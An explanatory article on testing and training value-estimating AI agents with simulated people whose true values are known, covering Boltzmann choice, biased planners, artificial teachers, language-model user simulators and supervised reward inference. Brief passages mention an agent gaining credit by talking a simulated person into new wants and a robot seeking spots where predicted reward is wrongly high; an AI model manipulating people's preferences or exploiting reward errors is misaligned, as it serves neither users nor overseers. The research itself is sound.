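# Training agents to estimate human values with simulated people whose true values are known

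## The problem of checking an estimate of someone's values

A value-estimating agent is an AI system that infers what a person wants from what the person does or says. Suppose a customer booking a flight writes "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and the JetBlue flight is the expensive one. An agent built only to follow instructions just books the seat. A value-estimating agent also infers that she probably likes the airline and may not mind paying more, though it would be rash to infer that she prefers high prices. It can use what it has inferred the next time, when JetBlue may not fly the route and the agent has to choose for her. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built an agent like this and a booking game for testing it, which later researchers have reused.

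Estimating someone's values from their behaviour is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a rule for which outcomes are good to find behaviour that achieves them, while the inverse version infers the rule from the behaviour.

An estimate of someone's values is hard to check because there is no record of their true values to compare it with. A program that recognises cats in photographs, by contrast, can be tested against labels that people have written. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, say that they have no access to the true values of any particular human being, and they give this as their reason for working with simulated people.

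### Why asking the person does not settle it

Checking an estimate of someone's values by asking them is difficult because psychologists have distrusted such answers for decades. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Wu then had 50 people compare pairs of AI-written answers and justify their choices. Four times per person, the answer they had rejected was shown as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and many went on to praise the answer they had rejected. These were quick judgements about unfamiliar text, so the figure is probably a poor guide to strongly held convictions. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes,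 which Wu also summarises, people caught between a third and a half of the swaps.

In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) studied a decision that people do care about, choosing a high school. In their first study, participants made 14 choices, each among three hypothetical schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and test scores. Participants then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute, and Cash and Oppenheimer calculated weights from the choices. Across four studies, the average correlation between the reported and calculated weights was between 0.34 and 0.54.

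Other evidence suggests that people have better self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, and found average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies had looked at only one attribute, which makes an accurate report easy, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Morris and colleagues attribute part of the earlier pessimism to a faulty assumption in older studies that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them together. Only 40% of the people in the newer experiments chose that way.

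So people's reports are sometimes good and sometimes not, and it is hard to tell in advance which. The larger problem is that none of these correlations can show which is right when a report and a set of choices disagree, because the weights that researchers calculate from choices are also estimates that need checking. Comparing two reports does not help much either. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI models, participants both rated and ranked the competing models, and within a single trial the two methods agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time.

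Another check is to have the agent predict what the person will do next. This is useful, but an agent can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the person's values. For example, if a smoker wants to quit but keeps failing, an agent that concludes she wants to smoke will still predict correctly that she will keep smoking.

### Choosing the values first

A researcher studying a real person has to guess the values behind their behaviour. Simulation avoids this problem by starting with the values. The researcher writes them down, and a simulated person, which is a program that stands in for a human, generates choices from them. The agent sees the choices but not the values, and the researcher then compares its estimate with what was written down.

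Researchers can choose a simulated person's values in many ways. *PREF-XAI* (2026), which studies how to choose explanations that suit a particular user, gives each criterion the user might care about a random number between 0 and 1, then rescales the numbers to add up to 1. The simulated participants in *From Weights to Words* (2026) care about only a few of the available dimensions and make noisy choices, and the researchers ran them through the same procedure as their human volunteers. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel assistants, the simulated person is a language model whose instructions contain a goal, some preferences and rules about when to mention them.

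A simulated person's values are true by stipulation. If the researcher specifies that the person cares about price, the researcher can't be wrong about it. Comparing the agent's estimate with the specified values therefore settles whether the estimate is correct. A perfect match means that the agent correctly inferred these values from this behaviour, but it doesn't show whether real people have values of the same form.

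Researchers can also assign known values to people played by humans instead of programs. Lin and colleagues gave paid human volunteers a randomly drawn set of flight preferences and asked them to play a customer who had them. The volunteers expressed these assigned preferences in their own words.

### Two possible travellers

In a small example, a simulated traveller cares only about price or only about duration, and the agent does not know which. Price and duration both run from 0 (low) to 1 (high). Flight X has price 0.2 and duration 0.8, so it is cheap and slow. Flight Y has price 0.8 and duration 0.2.

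The traveller's values take the form of a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Here the rule is a weighted sum:

R(flight) = (weight on price × price) + (weight on duration × duration)

Each traveller has a weight of −1 on the feature they care about, because they want less of it, and 0 on the other. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of reward function with four features in its flight recommendation experiments.

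A reward function does not yet say what anyone will do. For that the researcher needs a human model, an assumed rule that says how a person with given values will behave. The simplest would be that people always take the better option, but real people slip, get distracted and misread timetables. A common alternative is Boltzmann choice, in which better options are chosen more often but not always:

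P(X) = exp(β × R(X)) / [exp(β × R(X)) + exp(β × R(Y))]

The parameter β sets how reliably the traveller chooses the better option. At β = 0 the traveller is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows the probability of choosing the better one approaches 1. The figures for β = 2 are as follows.

| Traveller | Reward of X | Reward of Y | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-minded | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.77 |
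| Duration-minded | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.23 |

The rewards affect the choice only through the gap between them, which is 0.6 for both travellers. Multiplying the gap by β gives 1.2, so the traveller who cares only about price picks X with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 0.77. That traveller takes the more expensive flight nearly one time in four.

The agent has to reason in the opposite direction, from behaviour to values. It starts with a prior, the probability it gives each possible set of values before seeing any behaviour. Here the prior is one half for each traveller. After seeing behaviour, the agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior, the updated probability of each set of values. It multiplies the prior probability of each set by the chance that a person with those values would have behaved as observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

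If the traveller picks X, the two products are 0.5 × 0.77 and 0.5 × 0.23, and rescaling them gives a posterior of 0.77 for "price-minded". A price-minded traveller picks X three times in a row with probability 0.45, and a duration-minded one with probability 0.012, so three choices of X raise the posterior to 0.97. If the third choice were Y instead, it would cancel one of the earlier choices of X and return the posterior to 0.77.

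The weights and β appear in the formula only as a product, so a traveller with weight −2 and β = 1 chooses each option with the same probability as one with weight −1 and β = 2. An observer cannot tell from any number of bookings between X and Y whether the traveller cares a great deal and chooses carelessly or cares less and chooses more carefully. In a simulation, the researcher knows which is true because they set both numbers.

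### What the researcher gains

About one duration-minded traveller in eighty will choose X three times in a row by chance. An agent watching that traveller will become 97% confident in the wrong answer, even though its arithmetic is correct. Nobody would discover the mistake with a real customer, but a researcher can look up a simulated traveller's true values, mark the estimate as wrong, and count how often this happens across thousands of travellers.

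Researchers can collect a large number of demonstrations from simulated people because simulations cost almost nothing to run. Cash and Oppenheimer could reasonably ask each participant for 14 choices. In one set of tests, Giles and Chan ran 150 experiments with 181 demonstrations in each, for a total of more than 27,000. They could also have started again the next day with the same simulated people in the same state, whereas real participants would remember the previous session.

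The researcher also chooses how the simulated person falls short of perfect rationality. Real people have many failings at once, so nobody can recruit a volunteer whose only failing is short-sightedness about the future. This is one reason Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people in *Human irrationality*. Giles and Chan also used simulation to compare people who already know their surroundings with people who are still learning them. If the agent's estimates get worse when only that one thing changes, the change is probably the cause.

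Training an agent on real people could also harm them. The agent guesses badly at the start of its training, and a real customer would have to live with its bad bookings. Probing people's values can also change them. Wu cites work in which experimenters secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, which shifted how they intended to vote. With a simulated person, the researcher can restore the starting state after every run. If the researcher scores the agent against the values written down at the start, the agent earns no credit for talking the simulated person into wanting something else.

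### Parameter recovery

Psychologists used a version of this practice before AI researchers applied it to values. In cognitive modelling, a researcher writes equations for how people learn and choose, then finds the numbers that make the equations best fit a participant's behaviour. These numbers are supposed to describe something unobservable in the participant's mind, so the researcher has the same problem as the booking agent. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends a check called parameter recovery, in which the researcher generates artificial data from known numbers, runs the fitting method on those data, and sees whether the method returns the same numbers. If it doesn't, the code probably contains a mistake or the experiment is too weak to measure what it is meant to measure.

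Their own demonstration uses two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. Each artificial player makes 1,000 choices, which depend on two numbers set in advance: a learning rate, which sets how far each payout shifts the player's expectations, and the β of Boltzmann choice, which psychologists call the softmax rule. Over 1,000 repetitions with new values each time, the method recovered both numbers fairly well, though it recovered β best when its true value was between 1 and 10.

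The traveller example shows why high values of β are hard to recover. At β = 10 a price-minded traveller chooses X 99.8% of the time, and at β = 20 practically always. It would take hundreds of bookings to tell these two travellers apart, because even the first almost never chooses anything but X. When recovery fails in this way, researchers learn not to read much into a high β fitted to a real participant.

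Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, add that failing this check often means there is too little data, or that two parameters have effects on behaviour too similar to separate. They also admit that a few years earlier most studies, including their own, did not routinely run the check. It now looks fairly standard. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026) simulated 200 artificial participants with known parameters to justify fitting its model to human data, and Morris and colleagues also tested their fitting method on artificial decision-makers.

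Cash and Oppenheimer used planted values to check their own method of calculating weights from choices. For each human participant, they built a simulated respondent that chose strictly by the weights the human had reported. They then analyzed the simulated choices in the same way as the human ones. The correlation between stated and calculated weights averaged 0.79 for the simulated respondents, not 1, because the method added noise. The human average of 0.52 in the same study therefore looks somewhat less damning, though it is still well below what the method could have detected.

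Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best case, because the process behind a real person's behaviour is probably more complicated than any model a researcher could fit to it. In cognitive modelling, this caution applies to a preliminary step, before researchers study human participants. An agent that estimates values may depend more on simulated people, because they can provide both its training examples and its test.

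## How a simulated person turns chosen values into behaviour

The traveller choosing between flights X and Y made a single decision, so one formula was enough to turn their values into behaviour. Most of what people do takes several steps, and simulating that requires a planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, define a planner as a function that takes a description of the surroundings and a reward function, and returns a rule for what to do in each situation. The simulated person's true values go in the reward function, and everything else about them, including their mistakes, goes in the planner.

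Researchers write some planners as equations and train others on recordings of people. Many now skip the planner and instruct a language model to play the person. The more lifelike methods generally leave more doubt about whether the chosen values produced the behaviour.

### Planning by formula

The usual starting point is the Bellman equation, which gives the worth V of being in a situation s:

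V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from situation s to situation s′, and the sum runs over every s′ that might follow. r is the reward for that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The worth of one situation depends on the worth of the next, so a computer starts with a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the numbers barely change. An optimal planner then takes the action with the highest total, while a Boltzmann planner applies Boltzmann choice to the totals.

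In the equation, r represents the true values. A researcher can give a simulated person a bias by changing another part of the equation or by using a distorted version of r. Chan and colleagues did this by changing one part at a time. Some of their simulated people are described below.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each outcome | Raise it to the power n, then rescale | Overestimates their control over events if n is above 1 |
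| Chance of each outcome | Multiply it by exp(ω × worth of the outcome), then rescale | Optimistic if ω is positive, pessimistic if negative |
| Reward | Shrink large gains and losses, then multiply losses by c | Averse to losses if c is large |
| Weight on the future | Lower γ | Short-sighted |
| Number of times the equation is applied | Stop after h | Ignores anything more than h steps away |

Changing only the discount factor γ can make a simulated person short-sighted. Suppose a person can have a reward of 2 after one step or a reward of 10 after five steps, but not both. With γ = 0.9, the options are worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9, so the person waits. With γ = 0.5, they are worth 1.0 and 0.3, so the person takes the smaller reward. Both people have the same reward function, in which the later outcome is five times as good.

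The illusion of control changes the person's beliefs instead. If an action succeeds 80% of the time and n = 2, the person acts as though the chance were 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. Shah and colleagues built a similar overconfident person, who underestimates the risk of slipping into a large area of penalties on a grid and so takes the shortest route, close to its edge. Their underconfident person takes a long detour around penalties they would probably never have hit.

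Loss aversion is harder to separate from values. Chan and colleagues point out that a person who distorts the rewards before planning behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose rewards had that shape to begin with. We therefore can't tell from behaviour whether such a person wants what everyone wants but overreacts to losses, or cares more about losses. In a simulation, the question has an answer only because the researcher decided which part to call the values.

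### Temptation and false beliefs

Lowering γ makes a person impatient but consistent. Real people also make plans and then abandon them. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 when day 30 arrives. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) reproduced this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the worth of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how strongly the person favours the present.

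In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe and passes a donut shop. Suppose for illustration that the cafe is worth 10, the donut shop is worth 4, and k is 1. At the start, the donut shop is three steps away and the cafe is five, so their discounted values are 4/4 = 1.0 and 10/6 = 1.7, and Alice heads for the cafe. When she reaches the donut shop, it is worth its full 4, while the cafe, two steps further on, is worth only 10/3 = 3.3, so she goes in. With ordinary discounting she would not switch, because the ratio between the two values would stay the same as she walked.

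Evans and colleagues call Alice a naive planner. When she predicts her choice at the donut shop, she discounts rewards by their delay from where she is now. Beth, a sophisticated planner with the same preferences, resets the delay to zero when she predicts each later choice, because she will be discounting from that point when she makes it. She foresees that the donut would tempt her, so she takes a longer route to the cafe. If that route is seven steps, the cafe is still worth 10/8 = 1.25 to her at the start, more than the donut shop. Alice and Beth have identical values and the same k, but they end up in different restaurants solely because they use different delays to predict their own behaviour.

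Evans and colleagues also separated what a person believes from what is true. Their planner keeps a probability for each possible state of the world and updates these probabilities as the person sees more. A person who likes noodles and wrongly thinks the noodle shop is open will walk to a closed shop. The route depends on the person's values and beliefs, so the researcher has to record both.

These equations are simple, so people might not recognise the resulting behaviour as human. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people Alice's route or Beth's, after two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe, and asked them how plausible various explanations were. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation for Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible for Beth's. This shows that people find such behaviour intelligible, but not how often real people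 behave that way.

With any of these planners, if the code is correct, the researcher knows that the values caused the behaviour. Even a random slip has a known probability. The researcher can also change one weight in the reward function, rerun the same person with the same random numbers, and attribute any difference in behaviour to that weight.

### Artificial teachers

Many agents learn what someone wants by showing them two short clips of behaviour and asking which is better. To test such agents without paying people to watch clips, early researchers used an artificial teacher that added up the true reward in each clip and always picked the higher total. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered this unrealistic and added teachers with faults in *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests using simulated robots. The true values were the reward functions already built into tasks such as walking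 or pressing a button.

Lee and colleagues' simulated teacher declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward to reach a threshold, and calls a tie if the totals are very close. Otherwise it picks a clip by Boltzmann choice and then, with a set probability, gives the opposite answer by mistake. A short-sighted version multiplies the weight of each moment by 0.9 for every step back from the end of the clip, so a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one. Lee and colleagues switched on one fault at a time.

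Boltzmann choice gives wrong answers mostly when the clips are nearly equal, where a wrong answer matters little. The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, even if one robot is walking well and the other is lying on its back. Both kinds of wrong answer often hurt the learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested. Ties and refusals did much less damage, and on a difficult task with a four-legged robot they were more useful than perfect answers.

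Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the error-free teacher with real people. Fifty people judged each pair of clips of a simulated walker, and the majority answer was used for training. After one round of questions, the walker trained on human answers was ahead. Overall, the two sets of answers gave similar results until the tenth and last round, after which the human-trained walker fell behind. On the standing task, it then earned 61% of the reward achieved by training on the true reward function, compared with 96% for the walker trained by the error-free teacher. Metcalf and colleagues think people struggled once all the clips looked close to the target behaviour. A fixed error rate can't reproduce that pattern because it doesn't change between rounds. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating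 Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, defined teachers whose errors depend on what the clips contain.

### Learning from recorded people

A researcher who doubts every formula can instead train a neural network on recordings of what people did. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to predict a person's next action from the recorded situation. But testing value estimates requires knowing the values of the people recorded, and researchers turned to simulation because they lacked that knowledge for real people.

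Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) avoided this problem by assigning the values. They recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses in a version of Minecraft. Each player saw the house they were supposed to build as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, so the goal was known, provided the players were really trying to build that house. The player cloned from these recordings also receives a blueprint, and a researcher can give it a new one to make it build a house that nobody in the recordings built.

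The values are now one of the network's inputs, along with the current state of the building and the actions so far. The network learns the five players' habits as well as their response to the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a network with a memory of earlier actions predicted people better, and suggest that it could capture differences in skill between players. This makes the simulated person more realistic, but the researcher did not choose everything about them. If the cloned player misplaces a block, nobody can look up whether the network failed to follow the blueprint or copied a common mistake.

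Cloned players also tend to be worse than the people they imitate. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes this in chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy. One cause is that small errors build up. A misplaced block creates a situation unlike any in the recordings, so the next prediction is less reliable, and the cloned player strays further from what people did.

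Hybrid methods add planning to correct this. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had a program search for good moves while penalising it for departing from a cloned human player. In chess and Go the result played better than cloning alone and also predicted human moves more accurately. A parameter λ sets the size of the penalty. For a single choice, the best compromise between reward and imitation is

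P(action) is proportional to (chance that the cloned player takes it) × exp(reward of the action / λ)

If the cloned player has no habits and picks every action equally often, this is just Boltzmann choice with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, both habit and value affect what the player does. Suppose a cloned builder reaches for wood 90% of the time and stone 10%, but the blueprint calls for stone, which earns one more point of reward. With λ = 10, the builder picks stone 11% of the time, hardly more than from habit alone. With λ = 1 it picks stone 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.2, 94%. The researcher can therefore lower λ to make values affect behaviour more, but this makes the builder less like the people in the recordings. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models and chose a hybrid of this kind to train their assistant.

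### Language models playing a part

Formulas and cloned builders are little help when the agent has to hold a conversation, so researchers usually use a role-playing simulator, a language model instructed to act as a user with a given persona or aim. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) describes the common setup, in which an opening message gives the model a goal, along with any constraints and background. The model then writes the user's turns one at a time until it produces a stop signal.

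In a formula, the values determine the behaviour or its probability. In a role-playing simulator, they are an instruction that the model may not follow. The model produces each reply from the instruction, the conversation so far and its training, and no part of the calculation represents the values alone. If the traveller is a language model told to care about price, it may still book the expensive flight. The formula-based traveller does this 23% of the time by design. With the language model, the cause may be ordinary randomness, a loose reading of "care about price", or an instruction that had no effect. A researcher can estimate the instruction's average effect by running the model many times with and without it, but this does not explain any particular booking.

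Simulated users often fail to follow instructions when the task is long. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a role-playing simulator failed to carry out its assigned goal in 137 of 500 conversations. Half of the errors a second language model found in those conversations were goal drift, such as skipping a step or turning to a fallback option too early. A corrective method reduced the failures to 34. The assistant in these conversations chose the right tool more than 99.9% of the time, so it probably didn't cause the failures. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), which tested agents that search hospital records, researchers had to rerun some conversations because of errors. The most common error, at 42%, was a simulated user leaving out a condition it was supposed to mention. Without the rerun, the agent would have lost marks for missing a requirement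 it was never told and couldn't infer.

Simulated people do better in narrower roles. The simulated user in *AppWorld-UL* (2026) answers an agent's questions from a set of supplied facts, and the researchers read 312 of its replies and found only four wrong. But reporting a fact is much easier than acting on a value, because a value has to influence choices that the instruction doesn't mention.

A simulated person can sound like the assigned character without acting on that character's values. According to *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), most tests of role-playing check whether the text sounds like the character, so a simulated user could pass by talking like a thrifty person while buying the expensive flight. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) found a similar gap using the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, who may return some of it.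 The role-playing models' stated beliefs did not reliably match how they played.

### Whether language models express the values they are given

Two studies from 2026 tested assigned values directly and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built 1,238 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each persona had a position on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and authority, to secular ones, and the other runs from concern with security to concern with self-expression. Its instructions also contained a biography and a randomly assigned communication style. Three language models played these personas in 3,895 conversations about topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. Another language model read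 each persona's first two conversations and judged which values the persona expressed.

To meet the strict standard, a persona had to lean clearly towards its assigned values. A balanced position was enough to meet the lenient standard. Atif and colleagues then repeated the experiment on 82 personas, removing the demographic details but keeping the values.

| Model | Showed assigned values (strict) | Showed assigned values (lenient) | Strict, without demographic details |
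|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 39.0% |

Even by the lenient standard, between 47.5% and 62.9% of personas failed from the outset. Later conversations shifted the expressed values of at most 6.4% of personas. A persuasive communication style was the strongest predictor of failure in all three models. Atif and colleagues suspect that a model told to persuade produces generic arguments instead of the persona's own. Personas with a middling position on both scales made up 19.8% of the sample at the start, but only 6.6% to 13.0% of personas came across that way in the final assessment.

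The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The judge agreed only moderately with two human readers on a subset of 40 conversations, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The instructions also limited each reply to 30 words, and a few short remarks about shop attendance policies may not reveal a person's views on religion. Some personas may have been counted as failures because they had no occasion to show their values.

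Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, gave their models much simpler instructions. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include power, tradition and benevolence. Each prompt described one of these values in a sentence or so and told the model to imagine being a person who greatly values it. Seven language models then answered over five million questions from six psychological questionnaires. One measured values, and the other five covered behaviour and personality, including donations to charity, helping others and everyday habits.

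Yehudai and colleagues evaluated simulated populations rather than individual simulated people. They calculated how strongly each value was associated with the other values and with each behaviour, then compared these patterns with published results from human studies. The relationships among the ten values closely resembled the human ones, with similarity scores of 0.77 to 0.88 out of 1 for the best way of composing the population. For the links between values and behaviour, the average correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.46 to 0.68 depending on the model. The average also varied by questionnaire, from 0.78 for a game about giving money away to 0.39 for helping others. The human figures for the money game came from only 46 business students. The models may also have learned some of these patterns from published descriptions of Schwartz's well-known theory.

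The prompts explain part of the difference between the studies. A model can act more easily on one strong value described at the start of the prompt than on two positions, often moderate, mixed with a biography and a style of argument. The experiment without demographic details supports this, since removing them made Atif and colleagues' prompts more like the simpler kind and raised GPT-4o's strict score by 27 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from the choice of personas, because the 82 personas covered every combination of values evenly and the full sample did not. The tasks also differed. A questionnaire asks directly whether you help people, whereas in a discussion of irrigation the persona has to bring in its values unprompted.

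The scoring method probably matters more. Suppose a researcher tells 100 simulated people to value benevolence and another 100 to value power, and half of each group ignores the instruction. Those who follow it donate 90% of the time if they value benevolence and 30% if they value power, and those who ignore it donate 60% of the time. The two groups donate at average rates of 75% and 45%, so the link between benevolence and giving is in the right direction but half as strong as it should be. Yehudai and colleagues measure agreement on behaviour by correlating two sets of links, so halving the strength of every link would not change the score. A study of populations could therefore report an excellent match with humans, while a study of individuals reported that half the simulated people had failed.

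The individual result matters for testing a value-estimating agent because the agent is scored on each person separately. If 45 of 100 simulated people do not show their assigned values, an agent that read every conversation perfectly would still be marked wrong on most of those 45. An agent that had only learned how the language model talks by default might do nearly as well. Both studies used models well behind the best now available, so the failure rate may have fallen, but a researcher would have to measure it for the simulator in use. It is safer to let a formula make the simulated person's choices and use the language model only to put them into words.

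### Simulators trained on what users wrote

Models may role-play users poorly partly because they were trained as assistants. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) collects evidence that such models keep an assistant's habits when they play the user. They are too agreeable, their language is less varied than that of real people, and their personas drift over long conversations. The paper favours base models, which have learned to continue text of all kinds but have not been trained as assistants.

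Another option is to use a language model fine-tuned on real users' messages as the simulator. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict how an agent's surroundings will respond, describes a project by Tarek Naous and others. They took 384,000 existing conversations and swapped the roles, so that the model learned to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's replies.

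A simulator trained on ordinary conversations should sound more like a real user. It can learn how users phrase a request or lose patience, but it has no examples that pair someone's words with their true values. The Minecraft players, by contrast, had a blueprint, so a model trained to imitate them could learn how actions depend on it. A researcher can still put a value profile in the simulator's instructions, but should check, as before, whether the simulated person acts on it.

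## How an agent is trained to estimate values it cannot see

A simulated person's true values are hidden from the agent while it estimates them, because otherwise it would have nothing to infer. The training program can still use those values, either by revealing them afterwards as the right answer or by scoring the agent on how well its actions served them. Because the researcher knows every set of values a simulated person might have, they can sometimes calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same behaviour and train the agent to reach the same conclusions.

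### Learning from labelled behaviour

One early system learned simulated people's preferences without any labels for them. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict the behavior of simulated characters on a small grid. The grid held four objects in random places. Each character earned a reward for reaching an object, nearly always much more for one than for the others, and lost a little reward for every step. The network was given a character's behavior on earlier grids, then predicted the character's next move on a new grid and the object it would end up taking.

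The network had no access to the rewards, but it had to compress each character's past behaviour into two numbers. When Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted these numbers for 100 characters, those with the same favourite object appeared close together. A character's favourite object helps predict where it will go, so training had led the network to encode it. The researchers could recognise the pattern only because they knew every character's favourite.

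The network also learned how much to infer from a single trip. In one version, moving carried a large penalty for a fifth of the characters, so they usually took whatever was closest. If a character walked a long way to an orange object, the network predicted that the character would seek out orange again. It made a more cautious prediction when a character took the nearest object, because that character might only have been saving effort. The mix of characters in training served as the network's Bayesian prior.

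Learning to predict behaviour also taught the network that characters can be mistaken. In another experiment, objects sometimes swapped places out of a character's sight, and the network correctly predicted that the character would keep acting on what it had last seen. The network could not state what a character believed, so Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the characters to report where they thought each object was, and trained the network to predict these reports from behaviour alone. They doubted that this would work outside a simulation, because it requires access to other people's beliefs, and no one could list a person's beliefs about everything.

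The same approach works for values, as long as somebody knows them. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a network on pairs of behaviour and true rewards. One part of the network reads several examples of a person's behaviour and summarises them as a list of numbers. Another part takes this summary and any situation s, and predicts how much reward the person would get from s. The training program then looks up the true reward and adjusts both parts to reduce the average of

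(predicted reward of s, given the behaviour − true reward of s)²

The labelled situations don't have to be ones the person visited. The person's behaviour shows what they want, and the labels can cover any situation the agent might later encounter.

The two travellers from the booking example show what this kind of training produces. Suppose a network is trained on thousands of travellers who have each chosen the cheap, slow flight X once. About 77% of them care only about price, so a new flight with price p and duration d is worth −p to them. It is worth −d to the other 23%, who care only about duration. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean, −0.77p − 0.23d. An agent would get the same result by calculating the posterior and averaging over it, but the network was never given Bayes' rule, the prior or β.

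Schwarzer and colleagues proved more generally that, as the training data grows, the network's predictions approach the average reward under the posterior. An agent that maximises this average does as well as any agent could expect to do after seeing the same behaviour. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the right answer, that training finds the best fit, and that the labelled situations cover everything that could happen.

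An average is enough for choosing a flight, but it doesn't show how sure the agent is. The network would also predict −0.77p − 0.23d for a traveller who definitely cares about both features in those proportions. An agent deciding whether to ask a question first would need to distinguish that case from uncertainty about what the traveller values.

The proof also assumes that people behave the same way after training as they did in the training data. The researcher doesn't have to give the network a human model, but if simulated people generated the data, the researcher still had to write one into the simulator, and the network learns any mistakes in it. For example, if all the simulated smokers in the training data want to smoke, including those who complain about it, the network will estimate that a real smoker who says she wants to quit would prefer to keep smoking.

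Where the assumption holds, the method can work even when the behaviour is very strange. Schwarzer and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. The demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. They trained a robot on the network's predicted rewards. A score of 0 meant it finished no closer to the goal than it started, and 1 meant it finished at the goal. It scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true rewards. Three methods that tried to imitate the gestures scored 0 or less.

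Consistent mistakes were easier to learn from than random ones. If the arm always reaches for the mirror image of the goal, the network can learn to reflect the position back, but training cannot restore the information that random movements destroy. On a grid test designed by Shah and colleagues, the new method matched or beat their older one for every kind of flawed planner tested. The older method first learns a person's biases, then uses them to infer what the person wants from their behavior.

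Such training needs many labels. The main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each, or 12.8 million labels. In one set of tests, where the arm circled around a wrong position, cutting the number of tasks to 80 lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.81 for simple reaching and from 0.78 to 0.50 for picking and placing. A simulator can easily produce millions of labels, but real people could supply very few.

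Gaps in the labels caused most of the failures. The network sometimes predicted a high reward in places that had no labels, and the robot learned to go there instead of to the goal. An agent searching for high predicted reward will tend to find the places where the prediction is too high, so even a few errors can do a lot of damage.

### Copying an ideal reasoner

A label records what a person valued, but not what a sensible observer could have concluded from the evidence so far. If there are few enough possible values, a researcher can calculate that conclusion exactly and train the agent to match it. Qiu and colleagues did this for language models acting as flight-booking assistants.

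Their simulated customers care about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The weight on each feature is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where a negative weight means the customer prefers low values. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 without the one in which every weight is 0. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer chose. The customer always chooses the flight with the highest reward.

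Qiu and colleagues also built a program they call the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 customers as equally likely. After each round it rules out every customer who would have chosen differently, averages the weights of those who remain, and recommends the flight that scores highest using those average weights. It is right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. No assistant could expect to do better, because five choices usually leave several possible customers who would choose different flights next.

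Language models without special training did much worse. The best of the eight tested reached 58% after five rounds, and Google's small Gemma 2 model scored 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Most hardly improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes these models relying on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That rule fails here because as many of the simulated customers prefer high prices as low ones. These models are now old, and newer ones may need less help.

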